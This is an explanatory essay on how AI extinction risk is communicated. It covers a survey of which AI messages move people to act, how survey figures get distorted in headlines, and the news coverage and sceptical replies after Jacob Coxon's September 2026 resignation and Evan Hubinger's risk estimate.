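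### Messages that make people act

People can also fear an outcome without acting on it. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, asked 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025 which messages about AI would make them most likely to take action, such as signing a petition or contacting a representative. They tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk.

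Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four randomly chosen messages, and the person picked the most and least persuasive. Each message appeared about three times per person. This technique, called maximum difference scaling, stops people from rating everything as "very important".

Messages about jobs scored highest, those about children also did well, and those about existential risk scored lowest. Existential risk ranked worst or second-worst in most groups, and only fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that it scored poorly because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to relate to a danger with no connection to their own lives.

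The test only ranked the 18 messages against each other. Even the lowest-ranked message could have been extremely persuasive, so the result does not show that people are unafraid of extinction. The result also depends on how well three short texts were written. For example, one message about an AI therapist did so badly that it lowered the average for the whole mental health theme. But the ranking fits the June 2026 poll in which voters who expected extinction from AI seldom made it a political priority. The test came before the warnings of September 2026, which may have changed which messages persuade people.

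### How a survey becomes a headline

Reporters also quote experts' figures, and shortening a figure for a headline can change its meaning. The headlines in this table are invented, but the results come from the 2023 AI Impacts survey of researchers.

| Survey result | Shortened headline | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction or similar disempowerment through AI: median 5%, mean 16.2% | "On average, AI researchers see a 5% chance of extinction" | The median became a mean |
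| Of 661 people asked about losing control, 51% put the chance of such an outcome at 10% or more | "Half of AI researchers see a 10% risk of extinction" | A subset became the whole field |
| If human-level AI exists, median 5% for "extremely bad" long-run effects | "Researchers see a 5% chance of AI catastrophe" | The condition disappeared |

The first mistake makes researchers sound calmer than they are, because their mean was three times their median. Errors in the news therefore do not always exaggerate the danger.

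The second headline describes about 340 people as half of a profession, although most of the researchers invited did not reply. It also leaves out that the question specified loss of control as the cause, which was the wording that drew the highest answers.

The effect of the third mistake depends on how likely respondents think human-level AI is. A researcher who gives it a 60 per cent chance, and a 5 per cent chance of disaster if it arrives, puts the overall risk from human-level AI at 3 per cent. Leaving out the condition made little difference in this survey, but it matters for the Forecasting Research Institute's 2050 date for artificial general intelligence, which is also conditional.

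Academics make similar mistakes. Hoes and Gilardi introduce their experiments with the median estimate of 5 per cent from an earlier survey of machine learning researchers, and write that people now call this estimate "p(doom)". But the survey asked what human-level AI might lead to if it arrived, whereas a p(doom) does not usually assume that it will. A reader could also think that the whole field had agreed on a p(doom) of 5 per cent.

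### The warnings of September 2026

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He was 27 and had worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model, for three years at OpenAI and Anthropic. He accused both companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives".

Free Press Journal's *'It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade'* covers the rest of the thread. Coxon wrote that many people at OpenAI had not understood the stakes, while Anthropic understood them but felt it had to get there before someone less careful did. He was hopeful that American companies could agree to slow down, but thought that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on making models more capable.

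Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), replied that Coxon was right and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance of this at more than 10 per cent within the next decade. He also said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. According to NDTV, he wrote that the risk from present models was low, and that he was worried about superintelligence arising from AI that improves itself.

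Coxon's post had more than 100 million views by 10 September, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Another Fortune article (2026) counted at least four earlier resignations or mass statements over safety at leading AI companies since 2023, and gave Hubinger's public support as one reason this one had spread so much further. It is much harder for a company to discount the person in charge of the research meant to prevent the disaster than a former employee it can call disgruntled.

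Most of the headlines were close to what the two men had written. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) is accurate. Leong (2026), in *Anthropic Safety Researcher Quits, Warns AI Could Kill All Humans By 2036*, was less careful. Coxon had worked on pretraining, not safety, and had written about "the end of the decade". The year 2036 seems to come from Hubinger's ten-year estimate. Readers could also have mistaken Hubinger's figure for Anthropic's, but Open's *‘AI could kill us all’* reminded them that it was his own.

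Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reported Hubinger's figure alongside several others. Geoffrey Hinton had estimated a 10 to 20 per cent chance of human extinction from AI, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, a 25 per cent chance that things would go "really, really badly". The two estimates are of different events, since things could go really badly without killing everyone. Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board that week, expects people to lose control of superintelligence permanently if they build it without more robust alignment. Without that condition, his forecast would be far more pessimistic.

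### What the sceptics replied

Hussein Abbass, a professor of computing at UNSW Canberra, told the news agency AFP that percentages of this kind were "absolutely unscientific" and that the situation was still controllable. His remarks appeared in Gulf News. Abbass has a point, because no superintelligence has existed against which to check Hubinger's estimate. But the same objection applies to a very low estimate and to his own claim that the situation is controllable. Abbass still urged governments to regulate AI in an "agile" way.

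The computer scientist Cal Newport was more shocked by Hubinger's reply than by the resignation. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, he recalled hearing in 2023 about a former OpenAI engineer who was certain that runaway self-improvement was only months away. That prediction was wrong, which is a good reason to be wary of an insider's exact date. It is weaker evidence about whether the danger exists, since someone can be several years early in predicting a real event.

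Other sceptics again suspected marketing, because both companies were expected to go public soon. Coxon told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, so he had nothing to gain from a higher valuation. This is a strong answer for Coxon, but it doesn't apply to Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic.

Even Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, a well-known supporter of the warnings, made distinctions that would not fit in a short headline. He told AFP that fears of extinction did not concern current systems, and that he thought human misuse was the greater risk for the next year or two.

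### A few voices and a divided field

In this episode, the alarm began with two specialists and reached a huge audience through their own posts. The news then reported it, mostly in their own words, so the episode does not fit the contrast between calm experts and alarmist media. If journalists had softened the alarm, they would have misreported what the specialists said.

A better criticism of the coverage is that a few prominent people stood in for a divided field. Hubinger's figure is far above the typical researcher's. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, the median for extinction or similar disempowerment within 100 years was 5 per cent. Hubinger gave at least twice that for extinction alone, in a tenth of the time. If the yearly risk stayed constant, a 10 per cent chance per decade would add up over a century to

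$$1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 65\%$$

Hubinger does not necessarily believe this, because someone who expects the dangerous period to be short would not extend the risk this way. But "more than 10 per cent within a decade" is far from the general opinion of AI researchers.

Reporters relied on a small group of experts long before 2026. Ryazanov and colleagues cite research on 30 years of American and British news, which found that the ten most cited AI scholars took up 70 per cent of the media space and that news outlets favoured experts from industry over those from universities. This concentration can distort coverage in either direction. If those ten are calm, the whole field appears calm, and one famous scientist's change of mind can look like a change across the field.

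A view that comes from a few people can still be right, and Coxon and Hubinger were not alone. In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies had signed a letter asking the American government to support ways to pace AI development. But the letter gave no probability of extinction, so reporters could not use it to show how many signers agreed with Hubinger's estimate.
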